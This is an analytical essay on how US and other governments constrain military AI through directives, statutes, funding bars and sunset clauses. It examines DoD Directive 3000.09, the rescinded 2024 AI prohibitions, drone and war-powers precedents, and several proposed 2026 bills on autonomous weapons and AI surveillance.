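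These categories leave out much of the AI that the US military is known to use. A program that recommends a thousand targets a day may never get senior review, because a person approves each target or because the program is not legally a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon would have to change its definitions to treat the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system.

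A one-sentence waiver clause lets any of the reviewing officials ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The human judgment requirement is in another paragraph and still applies after a waiver, but the review is how the Pentagon checks that a weapon meets it. The waiver clause sets no expiry date, requires no public notice, and is available in the circumstances when a government most wants to avoid its own limits.

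A deputy secretary approved the 2023 text, so the same office can grant waivers and sign a replacement. The secretary or the president can also order a new version. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the approval process, with a flowchart and the working group, but added no major limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The next rewrite may go further. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter how he would manage the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and the Pentagon seems not to have announced a new version by early December. The 2023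 text is probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have changed it without publishing the result.

An annual review would keep the definitions closer to the technology, but it would also give officials a chance each year to weaken a rule whose original version lasted ten years. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the human judgment requirement into law, leaving the Pentagon less freedom to weaken the rule.

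### The prohibitions of 2024

In National Security Memorandum 25, signed on October 24, 2024, President Biden told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A companion framework barred them from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. It also barred them from removing humans from the actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

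The list was more specific than most promises about AI, but it had gaps. It banned tracking people "solely" for protesting, so it did not cover an agency that tracked a protester partly because of a suspected foreign contact. The framework also did not ban autonomous weapons or the purchase of bulk data on Americans.

Trump left the memorandum in place for the first 16 months of his second term. His June 2026 memorandum then rescinded it and its "associated guidance" in one sentence, ending the prohibitions after 19 months.

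In their place, the White House ruled out using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This is mostly a promise to obey existing law, so it doesn't restrict searches of purchased data, which agencies believe are lawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service". Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, which may contain restrictions that the public can't read. Nobody can sue to enforce any of this, because the memorandum expressly creates no legal rights against the government.

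### The assassination ban and the drone rules

An older American rule has kept its wording through nine presidencies while lawyers changed what it forbids. In 1975, a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and recommended a law against assassination. Congress never passed one, but President Ford issued an executive order against "political assassination" in 1976. President Carter dropped the word "political". President Reagan repeated the ban in 1981 in Executive Order 12333, which is still in force and, like the earlier orders, does not define assassination.

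Government lawyers decided what the ban on assassination covered. A 1989 memorandum by Hays Parks, a lawyer for the Army, concluded that it was not assassination to kill a legitimate military target in wartime, or someone in peacetime who posed an imminent threat to Americans. After September 11, 2001, the government applied this reasoning to members of al-Qaeda far from any battlefield. In 2010, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that the ban did not protect Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda organizer in Yemen.

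A drone strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki on September 30, 2011. He was the first American since the Civil War whom the government had targeted and killed as an enemy combatant without a trial, according to *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling*. The public could not read the Justice Department's 2010 opinion on the legality of killing him until 2014, when a court forced its release.

No president had to repeal the ban. Reinterpreting it was much less politically damaging, partly because the reasoning stayed secret for years. Parks's distinction has some merit, since few people would call shooting an enemy general in wartime an assassination. But the executive also decided who counted as an enemy and which threats were imminent. The ban may still discourage officials from proposing poisoning plots like those the Church committee exposed, but there is no good way to measure that.

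Presidents changed their rules for drone strikes more openly. In 2013, President Obama adopted guidance for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials needed near certainty that the strike would kill no civilians. *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling* interprets such procedures as signals of the kind Posner and Vermeule described and predicts that they will remain robust across administrations.

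Presidents have kept writing procedures for strikes, but how strict those procedures were has depended on who was president. In 2017, Trump replaced Obama's guidance on strikes, dropping the requirement of an imminent threat and letting lower-ranking officials approve more strikes. Biden tightened the rules again in 2022, and Trump loosened them in 2025, according to CBS News.

The executive could exempt a place from Obama's guidance without changing the guidance, which did not apply in areas of active hostilities. The executive decided which areas those were. Obama designated the Libyan city of Sirte as one in 2016, and Trump designated parts of Yemen and Somalia in 2017. Reporting requirements were just as easy to undo. Obama ordered annual public reports on strikes and civilian deaths outside war zones in 2016, and Trump revoked that requirement in 2019.

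### Japan changes its interpreter

The Japanese case tests whether a respected legal office inside the government can resist pressure for longer. Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and forbids the country to maintain "war potential". Governments had long read it as allowing the minimum force needed to defend Japan. From 1972 they explicitly held that it ruled out collective self-defense, which means using force to help an ally under attack.

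The Cabinet Legislation Bureau defended this reading. The bureau is a small office of government lawyers that checks draft laws and advises the cabinet on the constitution. Its opinions carried unusual weight because Japan's Supreme Court has avoided ruling on major defense questions. By custom, the head of the bureau came from its own senior staff, but the cabinet made the appointment and no law required it to follow the custom.

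Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to allow collective self-defense, but amending the constitution would have taken a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. In August 2013 he instead replaced the head of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau with Ichiro Komatsu, a diplomat who had never worked there and who favored a new interpretation of the constitution. Komatsu fell ill and left in May 2014, and a career official from the bureau succeeded him. On July 1 the cabinet adopted the new interpretation with the bureau's acquiescence. The Mainichi newspaper later reported that the bureau had kept no record of its internal deliberations on the change.

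Japan's old reading of its constitution had lasted 42 years, far longer than any American drone policy, and the 2014 decision kept some of its limits. Japan may use force to help an ally under attack only if the attack threatens Japan's own survival, no other suitable means exists, and it uses the minimum force necessary. Parliament passed laws to implement the decision in 2015, after large protests. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau had made reinterpretation harder for decades, but its independence rested on a custom that one appointment could break. A government that wants people to trust its legal advisers on military AI would have to give up some of its power to choose and replace them.

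### What internal rules do to the staff

Internal rules are still useful, because most people in an army or an intelligence agency follow a rule without considering whether someone could repeal it. Under Directive 3000.09, the services must train and certify operators, test weapons against realistic opposition, and build controls that operators can understand and use to switch the weapons off. Once a contractor has designed a weapon around an operator and units have trained with it, removing the operator takes time and money. Posner and Vermeule argue similarly that long-term defense procurement narrows a president's later choices and creates groups that will defend the policy.

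Internal legal opinions have also stopped surveillance, at least briefly. In March 2004, Jack Goldsmith, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel and later a co-author of *Law for States*, concluded that part of the NSA's secret surveillance program, which his office had earlier approved, had no adequate legal basis. President Bush renewed the program without the Justice Department's agreement, then backed down when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The NSA stopped collecting Americans' internet metadata in bulk, but resumed in July after a secret court accepted a different legal theory.

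Goldsmith's opinion had force because several powerful officials were ready to lose their jobs over it. The president's lawyers had not written a stronger rule in the meantime. If the officials had been more compliant, the public would probably not have known of any objection.

Recent evidence from the Pentagon is less encouraging. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. By February 2026, the office that has overseen responsible AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Officials also acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's guidelines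 (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The GAO's findings suggest that a secretary can weaken a rule by leaving too few people to apply it, without repealing, reinterpreting or deliberately breaching it. They do not show that any weapon went without a senior review it needed. As NPR notes, Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI, and career staff who want promotion can see what he values.

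### Weapons and searches

An internal directive can constrain autonomous targeting more than surveillance, because building a weapon takes longer than running a search. Designers, testers, lawyers and senior officials all handle a new weapon, and any of them may object. Their work also leaves records. In peacetime, when fielding a weapon a year early gains little, these checks may be enough to stop a careless project. In a war, a deputy secretary can waive the review in an afternoon. Publishing the number of waivers and giving each an expiry date would make it harder to waive reviews quietly.

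An analyst can start a new kind of search with a model and data that the agency already has. There is no development period in which reviewers could object, so the rule depends on the analyst's training, the software's access controls and the agency's lawyers. These safeguards can prevent much casual misuse but offer little protection when senior officials order the search and have a legal opinion supporting it, as happened at the NSA after 2001.

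For surveillance, the most useful promise a president could make on his own authority is probably to publish such opinions before agencies rely on them, removing only operational details. He could revoke that promise too, but he would have to do so publicly. Until he did, an agency that secretly decided that searching millions of purchased records was not surveillance would be breaking the president's promise.

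## Statutes and control of money

A president can revoke his own directive, but he needs Congress to change a statute or to pay for anything expensive. England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 provides the best-known evidence that depending on a legislature in this way makes a government's promises believable.

### The Crown and its lenders

The Stuart kings borrowed often and repaid unreliably. They forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt. North and Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that lenders discounted even a king's sincere promises because he had the power to rewrite the terms of a loan whenever he ran short of money.

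After 1688 the Crown could not raise taxes without Parliament, which also gained the right to audit the Crown's spending. Parliament set aside particular taxes to repay particular loans. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. Later monarchs also knew that Parliament had recently replaced a king.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, while England fought an expensive war against France. The government paid 14 percent on a long-term loan in 1693, 8 percent in 1698 and 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast take these figures to show that control of money had made the Crown's promises credible.

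Other historians doubt this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved with wars and with rates in Holland. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less well. Gregory Clark (1996) found that returns on land and other private assets did not shift around 1688, which suggests that owners had felt secure long before. David Stasavage (2007) found that the government borrowed more cheaply under the Whigs, the party closer to its creditors, than under the Tories.

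The critics are probably right about interest rates, but the growth in debt suggests that Parliament's control helped. People lent enormous sums to a state that had defaulted within living memory, although rising tax revenue must also have reassured them. Lenders took decades to trust Parliament's control fully, and their trust depended on who sat in Parliament.

English lenders also had two advantages over the people a limit on military AI protects. A lender knew on the due date whether the Crown had paid him, and if it hadn't, he could refuse the next loan. An American whose records an agency has searched usually doesn't know about the search and has nothing to withhold from the government in response.

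### What a statute adds, and where it leaks

Repealing an American statute normally takes 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. A statute is therefore much harder to repeal openly (R in the earlier test) than a directive. It does much less to prevent reinterpretation (I), and can even make a bad reading harder to correct.

If Pentagon lawyers decided that a ban on AI "monitoring" does not cover purchased data, Congress could pass a clarifying law, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep an interpretation that most of Congress rejects. In 2019, both houses voted to end American support for the Saudi war in Yemen. President Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate's override attempt got only 53 votes.

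Congress used to pass laws with clauses that let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such clauses unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Vague drafting makes reinterpretation even easier. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the AI provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. The act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for AI models and to grade them by "ultimate use case-based risk", but defines neither term. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a surveillance tool shared by twenty analysts would not qualify.

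Courts can enforce even a clear statute only if someone has standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their messages, since the surveillance was secret. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Court had ruled that a taxpayer could not sue to make the CIA publish its spending. A citizen who suspects that an agency is spending money on a forbidden program may therefore be unable to sue, because secrecy can hide the evidence that the program affects them and being a taxpayer is generally not enough.

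### When Congress cuts off the money

Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress can use this power to pass a funding bar, a provision in a spending law that forbids using public money for a stated purpose. It can put the bar in a bill that the president needs, so that he cannot veto the bar without also vetoing his own budget. But a bar in an annual spending law normally lapses at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress repeats it.

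Some funding bans have worked. In 1973, Congress barred spending on combat in Indochina after August 15, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. In January 2009, President Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year, but Congress barred spending on moving its detainees to the United States, and 41 men were still held there when he left office in 2017.

These bans covered conspicuous acts for a reason. People would notice if a government bombed a country or flew a prisoner to Illinois, and lawyers would struggle to argue that the flight was not a "transfer."

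Congress had less success with a less conspicuous condition on the same prison, which required 30 days' notice before any detainee left Guantánamo. In 2014, Obama sent five Taliban members to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier and told Congress only as it happened. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had unlawfully spent $988,400 on the transfer. The administration replied that the notice rule could not constitutionally stop a president from protecting an American's life. Spending money without an appropriation can be a crime, but prosecutors did not charge anyone.

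In the 1980s, Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. President Reagan's staff then raised money for the Contras from foreign governments. They also secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the profits to the Contras. Some officials argued that the ban did not cover the National Security Council because it was not an intelligence agency. The scheme lasted until the press exposed the arms sales in 1986.

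The closest precedent for AI surveillance is Total Information Awareness. In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began building tools to find terrorists by searching travel, financial, medical and other records for suspicious patterns. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser during the Contra affair, ran the program. The public reaction was hostile, and in September 2003 Congress barred any spending on it under "this or any other Act".

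The same provision exempted a set of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign counterterrorism intelligence, described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only for military operations abroad, or for intelligence work conducted entirely overseas or entirely against non-US citizens. In 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the program's main components had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new code names. He later reported that the research on protecting privacy had ended.

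Congress had authorized the exception, so this may not have been a breach. The funding ban ended the public program and may have kept the surviving tools away from Americans' records, though outsiders could not check. But members of Congress had secretly paid for some of the program's tools, so voters who thought Congress had stopped the research were partly wrong. Control of money restrains an agency only as far as legislators want to restrain it, and a classified budget lets them secretly fund work they publicly oppose.

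### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973 to stop presidents from fighting long wars without its approval. A president who sends forces into "hostilities," which the resolution does not define, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must end their involvement after 60 days, or 90 if they need the extra time to withdraw safely, unless Congress authorizes them to stay.

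NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. President Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although under the War Powers Resolution a spending law does not count as authorization unless it expressly states that it does. When members of Congress sued, a federal appeals court held that they lacked standing.

In 2011, American aircraft and drones were still attacking targets in Libya when the 60 days allowed by the War Powers Resolution ran out. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Office of Legal Counsel thought the limit applied, but Obama preferred the opinion of Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. Koh argued that the operation fell short of "hostilities" because its mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the US was using limited force.

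The Trump administration took a similar position in 2025, as the 60-day limit approached for its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. It told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities, mainly because drones carried them out from too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

On this reading, an operation counts as "hostilities" only if it endangers American forces, so a campaign that autonomous weapons fight alone might never start the clock. The law has thus become weaker as machines replace soldiers, even though no one has amended it. A 2021 bill by Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders would have counted force that the military uses remotely as hostilities, but Congress did not pass it.

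### Law or politics

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue from cases like these that Congress is too slow and too poorly informed to control a modern president by statute, and that judges defer to him in emergencies. They regard the War Powers Resolution and similar laws of the 1970s as failures. They think politics restrains presidents instead, through elections, public opinion and the need to keep the trust of people whose help presidents want.

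Aziz Huq answered them in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012). He points out that presidents do lose to Congress on matters they care about, as Obama did over his plan to close Guantánamo. He also argues that law and politics are hard to separate, because much of the political pressure on a president works through legal institutions. Voters can punish a president because a law fixes the date of the election, and members of Congress can embarrass him at a hearing because they have the power to summon officials and demand documents.

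The Libya operation is consistent with both views. Obama avoided the statute's limit with a legal argument that his own Justice Department did not accept, as Posner and Vermeule would expect. But the statute's deadline gave his critics a specific date to point to, and he had to justify continuing past it. Within weeks, the House rebuked him and rejected a resolution to authorize the operation, though it also refused to cut off funding.

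Huq is more convincing about conspicuous acts, such as moving prisoners. When the public can see what the government does, people can use a statute to recognize cheating, which is one of the things Levinson said reciprocity needs. Posner and Vermeule's account should worry anyone who relies on a statute to stop secret surveillance, because their own alternative fails there too, since voters can't punish a search they never hear about.

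### What the 2027 defense bill would require

Until now, Congress has used the NDAA mainly to learn what the Pentagon does with Directive 3000.09. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing to the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's senior review. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed. These rules give someone outside the executive a chance to object to a waiver, but they don't prevent one.

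The Senate Armed Services Committee's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027 would move from requiring reports on military AI to regulating it. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An NDAA has become law every year for more than six decades, so it is a good way to pass limits that might not pass alone. In 2023 it also included a short extension of Section 702. But a later Congress can remove the limits just as easily through the next year's NDAA.

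Most of the AI language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. Arms Control Today reports that the committee added substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The resulting text directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping people responsible. In their summary of the bill, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) argue that the United States must move as fast as China and Russia, but carefully.

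The committee text would turn the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Officials could then no longer delete the phrase by signing a new directive, but they might still decide what it means. The Coons-Reed bill tries to define it with two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate or high risk. The levels classify weapons by danger, but they don't specify how much a person has to know or decide before a Level 2 weapon fires.

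**Operator intervention.** Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop its use of force and take manual control when it fails. These requirements are more concrete than "judgment" because a tester can check whether a switch works. In Kelly's bill, however, the same requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several of them only "when appropriate given system design". If those qualifiers stay in the final law, a contractor could design a weapon that loses contact with its operator and then argue that intervention was not appropriate to the design.

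Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. This may be the most valuable provision for limits on autonomous targeting, because wreckage seldom provides such evidence. But the Pentagon would own the records, and the text as reported gives victims no right to see them.

The bill would write the existing weapons review process into law. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work under realistic conditions. The Coons-Reed version would require reviewers to recheck each weapon every three years, but it is looser than the current directive in other respects. The under secretary for research would verify weapons and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding them, whereas the directive requires approval from three officials. The under secretary could also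 waive an updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict, with no stated maximum.

The committee described a "centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, 2026) that would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The idea appears in Kelly's bill, which models it on aviation safety reporting and would have the Pentagon brief Congress on the results in secret twice a year. Aviation reporting works partly because pilots who report honestly receive some protection from punishment. Kelly's bill would take a first step toward similar protection by letting operators raise concerns about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

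**Nuclear weapons.** The bill would bar AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A president is unlikely to want a machine to make this decision, so the ban would barely constrain him and would probably hold. It would not cover AI that reads early-warning data or recommends a response. It also would not cover nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to restrict in a separate bill.

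The Coons-Reed bill also contains ten exceptions to the human judgment and review requirements. One would let the Pentagon field a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress. The exception would not apply if any defense committee objected within 30 days. After *Chadha*, an administration could argue that one committee's objection has no legal force. A court might strike down the whole exception, or it might remove only the veto and leave the secretary free to field the weapon. A separate clause would still forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the limits on such a weapon would again depend largely on how that phrase is interpreted.

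### One search under five bills

The bills before Congress differ most on surveillance. Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants to run a model over location data from brokers to find everyone who attended a series of protests.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, from March, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", whatever the origin of the data. This would forbid a search through everyone's movements, which has no individual basis. The secretary of defense could waive the bill's rule on autonomous weapons for a year at a time, but not its rule on surveillance. The bill's absolute prohibition is weak because it covers only AI that the Pentagon uses "solely" to monitor protected activities such as protest. An agency that also claims a security purpose would fall under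 the looser rule requiring a legal basis.

Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026 is more detailed. It would prohibit using AI to infer religion or political identity, or to track anyone's location in the United States unless a court order or other law authorized it. It would also stop the Pentagon from using AI to buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and would apply the same limits to any agency the Pentagon shared the results with.

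Yet Schiff's list of exceptions exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the section containing all these bans. A program that searches a database is not a weapon, so the exception, read literally, could cancel most of the surveillance bans. Judges usually avoid readings that defeat a section's purpose, so a court might still apply the bans if a case ever reached one. But a government lawyer could rely on the literal reading in a secret opinion. Schiff or a colleague could fix this by deleting one cross-reference.

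The Coons-Reed text appears weaker than Slotkin's because of its exceptions. It requires a warrant based on probable cause, "regardless of the origin of the data used", but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". A second exception applies to the whole list of prohibitions and allows anything "provided in another statute". Agencies maintain that they buy and search commercial data lawfully. If they are right, this provision would forbid little that existing law permits.

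| Bill | Autonomous targeting | The search for protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Human judgment and supervision over lethal force; renewable one-year waivers | Forbidden, with no waiver |
| Schiff | A named commander keeps ultimate control | Forbidden, unless the exception for non-weapons applies |
| Coons-Reed | Human judgment, with ten exceptions | Needs a warrant, unless other law permits it |
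| Kelly-Subramanyam | Ultimate human responsibility; certification of unsupervised weapons | No rule |
| Beyer-Barrett-Jacobs | Human judgment over lethal force | None announced |

The last of these is the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill from July 17 sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican. Their announcement, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), does not mention surveillance. Representative Don Beyer promised that a human would always remain "in the loop", but the announcement describes the legal requirement as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase, which may not require a human decision on each target.

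The waiver in Slotkin's bill is stricter than anything in the directive. The secretary would have to sign it personally and certify that the weapon departs from its commander's intentions no more often than trained people doing the same job. A weapon that relied on the 2024 version of Maven to identify targets would have had trouble meeting that standard, since human analysts were much more accurate. The bill also requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, so rewriting the directive later could not loosen the rule.

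In the week before the committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to enter the NDAA's base text, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). The committee instead followed Coons and Reed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's text as a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Arms Control Today finds the text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals, and if the committee kept the Coons-Reed exceptions, "ban" is too strong. The parties seem to have agreed more easily on weapons than on searches.

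### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these limits had become law by early December. The House passed its NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On July 23, senators withdrew a motion to take up their committee's version (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final text since.

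The separate bills by Slotkin, Schiff, Kelly, and Coons and Reed, along with the House bill on human judgment, seem to have gone no further than committee. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The committee's text has the best chance of becoming law because it is part of a bill that Congress nearly always passes. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which suggests that some limits could survive the negotiations. The surveillance provision is more likely to be dropped than the others because fewer of the rival bills contain a similar provision.

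The defense spending bill, where Congress would normally put a funding bar, was also unfinished. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported that three of the four committees that handle the defense bills had completed their versions by August. The fourth, the Senate Appropriations Committee, was working from a draft dated November 15, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives priority to munitions, drones, missile defense, shipbuilding and similar needs, but not to limits on AI surveillance or autonomous targeting. The final bill could still include a funding bar among its general provisions, since a bar needs only a sentence.

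Congress does use money to discipline the Pentagon in smaller ways. *Senate Bill 4784*, the committee's NDAA, would restrict travel funds for the offices of the secretary of defense and the under secretary for research, and would withhold the Air Force secretary's travel money until he briefed Congress on a laboratory project. Lawmakers could similarly withhold senior officials' travel money until the Pentagon delivered an overdue AI waiver notice. Such a penalty is small enough for Congress to use and falls on the officials responsible.

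### What money can reach

Control of money works fairly well for limiting autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has to justify its major programs to congressional committees, whose members and staff can ask what a weapon does. A defense secretary who wanted to field a prohibited missile would need years of appropriations. Control of money is weaker once a weapon exists. If a drone already carries the sensors and explosive, a software update might remove the operator at almost no extra cost. A statute therefore has to cover software changes as well as new purchases, as Schiff's bill does by requiring a new review when an algorithm materially changes.

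Congress can't stop AI surveillance by withholding money. At the prices in the Hacker News experiment, a million attempts to identify people would cost less than four dollars of every million in the $1.07 trillion that the president requested for defense in 2027. A funding bar would still make the searches illegal and might deter a careful official. But no committee would notice such a small expense, and none of the four Senate bills gives people the right to sue if an agency searched their records.

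Buying the data is easier to control because it is the one step where the agency needs an outside seller. The agency has to sign a contract with a broker before its analysts can search anything, and the broker sends invoices. If a statute banned buying bulk data about Americans, with no classified exception, auditors could check for violations by looking for these contracts and payments. The ban would not cover data that the government already holds or can collect under Section 702.

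## Powers that expire unless renewed

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, anyone who wants Congress to ban a form of surveillance has to win a series of votes, while the agencies that want to keep it need only one of those votes to fail. With one, those who want to keep the power have to win the votes to renew it.

### Who has to win the vote

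Suppose a president has permanent authority to search Americans' data. If Congress votes to repeal it, he can veto the repeal, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. If the authority has an expiry date, 41 senators can end it by refusing to close debate on the renewal, or half of the House can end it by voting against renewal, and the president has no bill to veto. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, adds that this gives Congress bargaining power. It can offer to renew the authority with a warrant requirement, and a president who vetoes that bill loses the authority altogether.

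A date is also harder to reinterpret than a purpose. In 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and anyone who had harbored them. Legislators thought this wording was a sufficient limit and set no expiry date. By 2018, as Lauenroth recounts, presidents had cited the authorization nearly forty times, for operations in countries as far apart as Niger and Yemen. A government lawyer can argue that a new militant group is an "associated force" of al-Qaeda, but it is much harder to argue that an expired law still applies.

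Lauenroth's other example is less persuasive. In 2021, the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, but the Senate never voted, and the authorization survived until late 2025. He argues that the same House votes would have ended it if it had needed renewal. But President Biden supported the repeal, so members risked little by voting for it. They might have voted differently if a president had been demanding the power.

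An expiry date weakens a government's commitment when it applies to a restriction rather than a power. The government can then escape the limit by waiting, without repealing, reinterpreting or breaching it, and the people who want to keep the limit have to win the vote. The federal ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 for ten years, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Several limits on military AI have the same weakness. A funding bar normally lapses with the fiscal year, the Pentagon's annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons stop after 2029, and the House's defense bill of July 2026 reportedly contains a target-confirmation rule that would last five years.

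The weapons described in technical restrictions may be obsolete in five years, which is a fair reason to let the restrictions expire. Congress could instead address this by setting a date to review the restrictions and keeping them in force in the meantime.

### Renewal is the usual result

Legislatures have used sunset clauses most visibly in counterterrorism laws, and they have usually renewed the powers.

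In 2003, Australia's parliament let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, compel people to answer questions and detain them for up to a week to gather intelligence on terrorism. The opposition agreed only because the powers would expire after three years. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) reports that parliament then renewed them for ten years, although its own committee had recommended five. In 2012 Bret Walker, the official who monitored Australia's security laws, found no scenario, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power, which ASIO had never sought to use. He also proposed six restraints on the questioning power, and parliament adopted one. In 2014 parliament extended both powers to 2018 without waiting for the review that was supposed to inform the decision. It repealed the detention power in 2020, 17 years after creating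 it, and widened the questioning power in the same law.

British ministers could impose "control orders" on terrorism suspects whom they could not put on trial. The power expired every year unless both houses approved its continuation. In 2010 the Commons did so by 206 votes to 85, according to UK Parliament's *Commons renews control orders under 2005 Terrorism Act* (2010). A parliamentary committee had asked for renewal by a new act, which members could have amended, but the UK Government replied that a yes-or-no vote remained appropriate. Control orders ended in 2011 because a new coalition government replaced them with milder measures. In October 2016, the Commons agreed without debate to continue those measures, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

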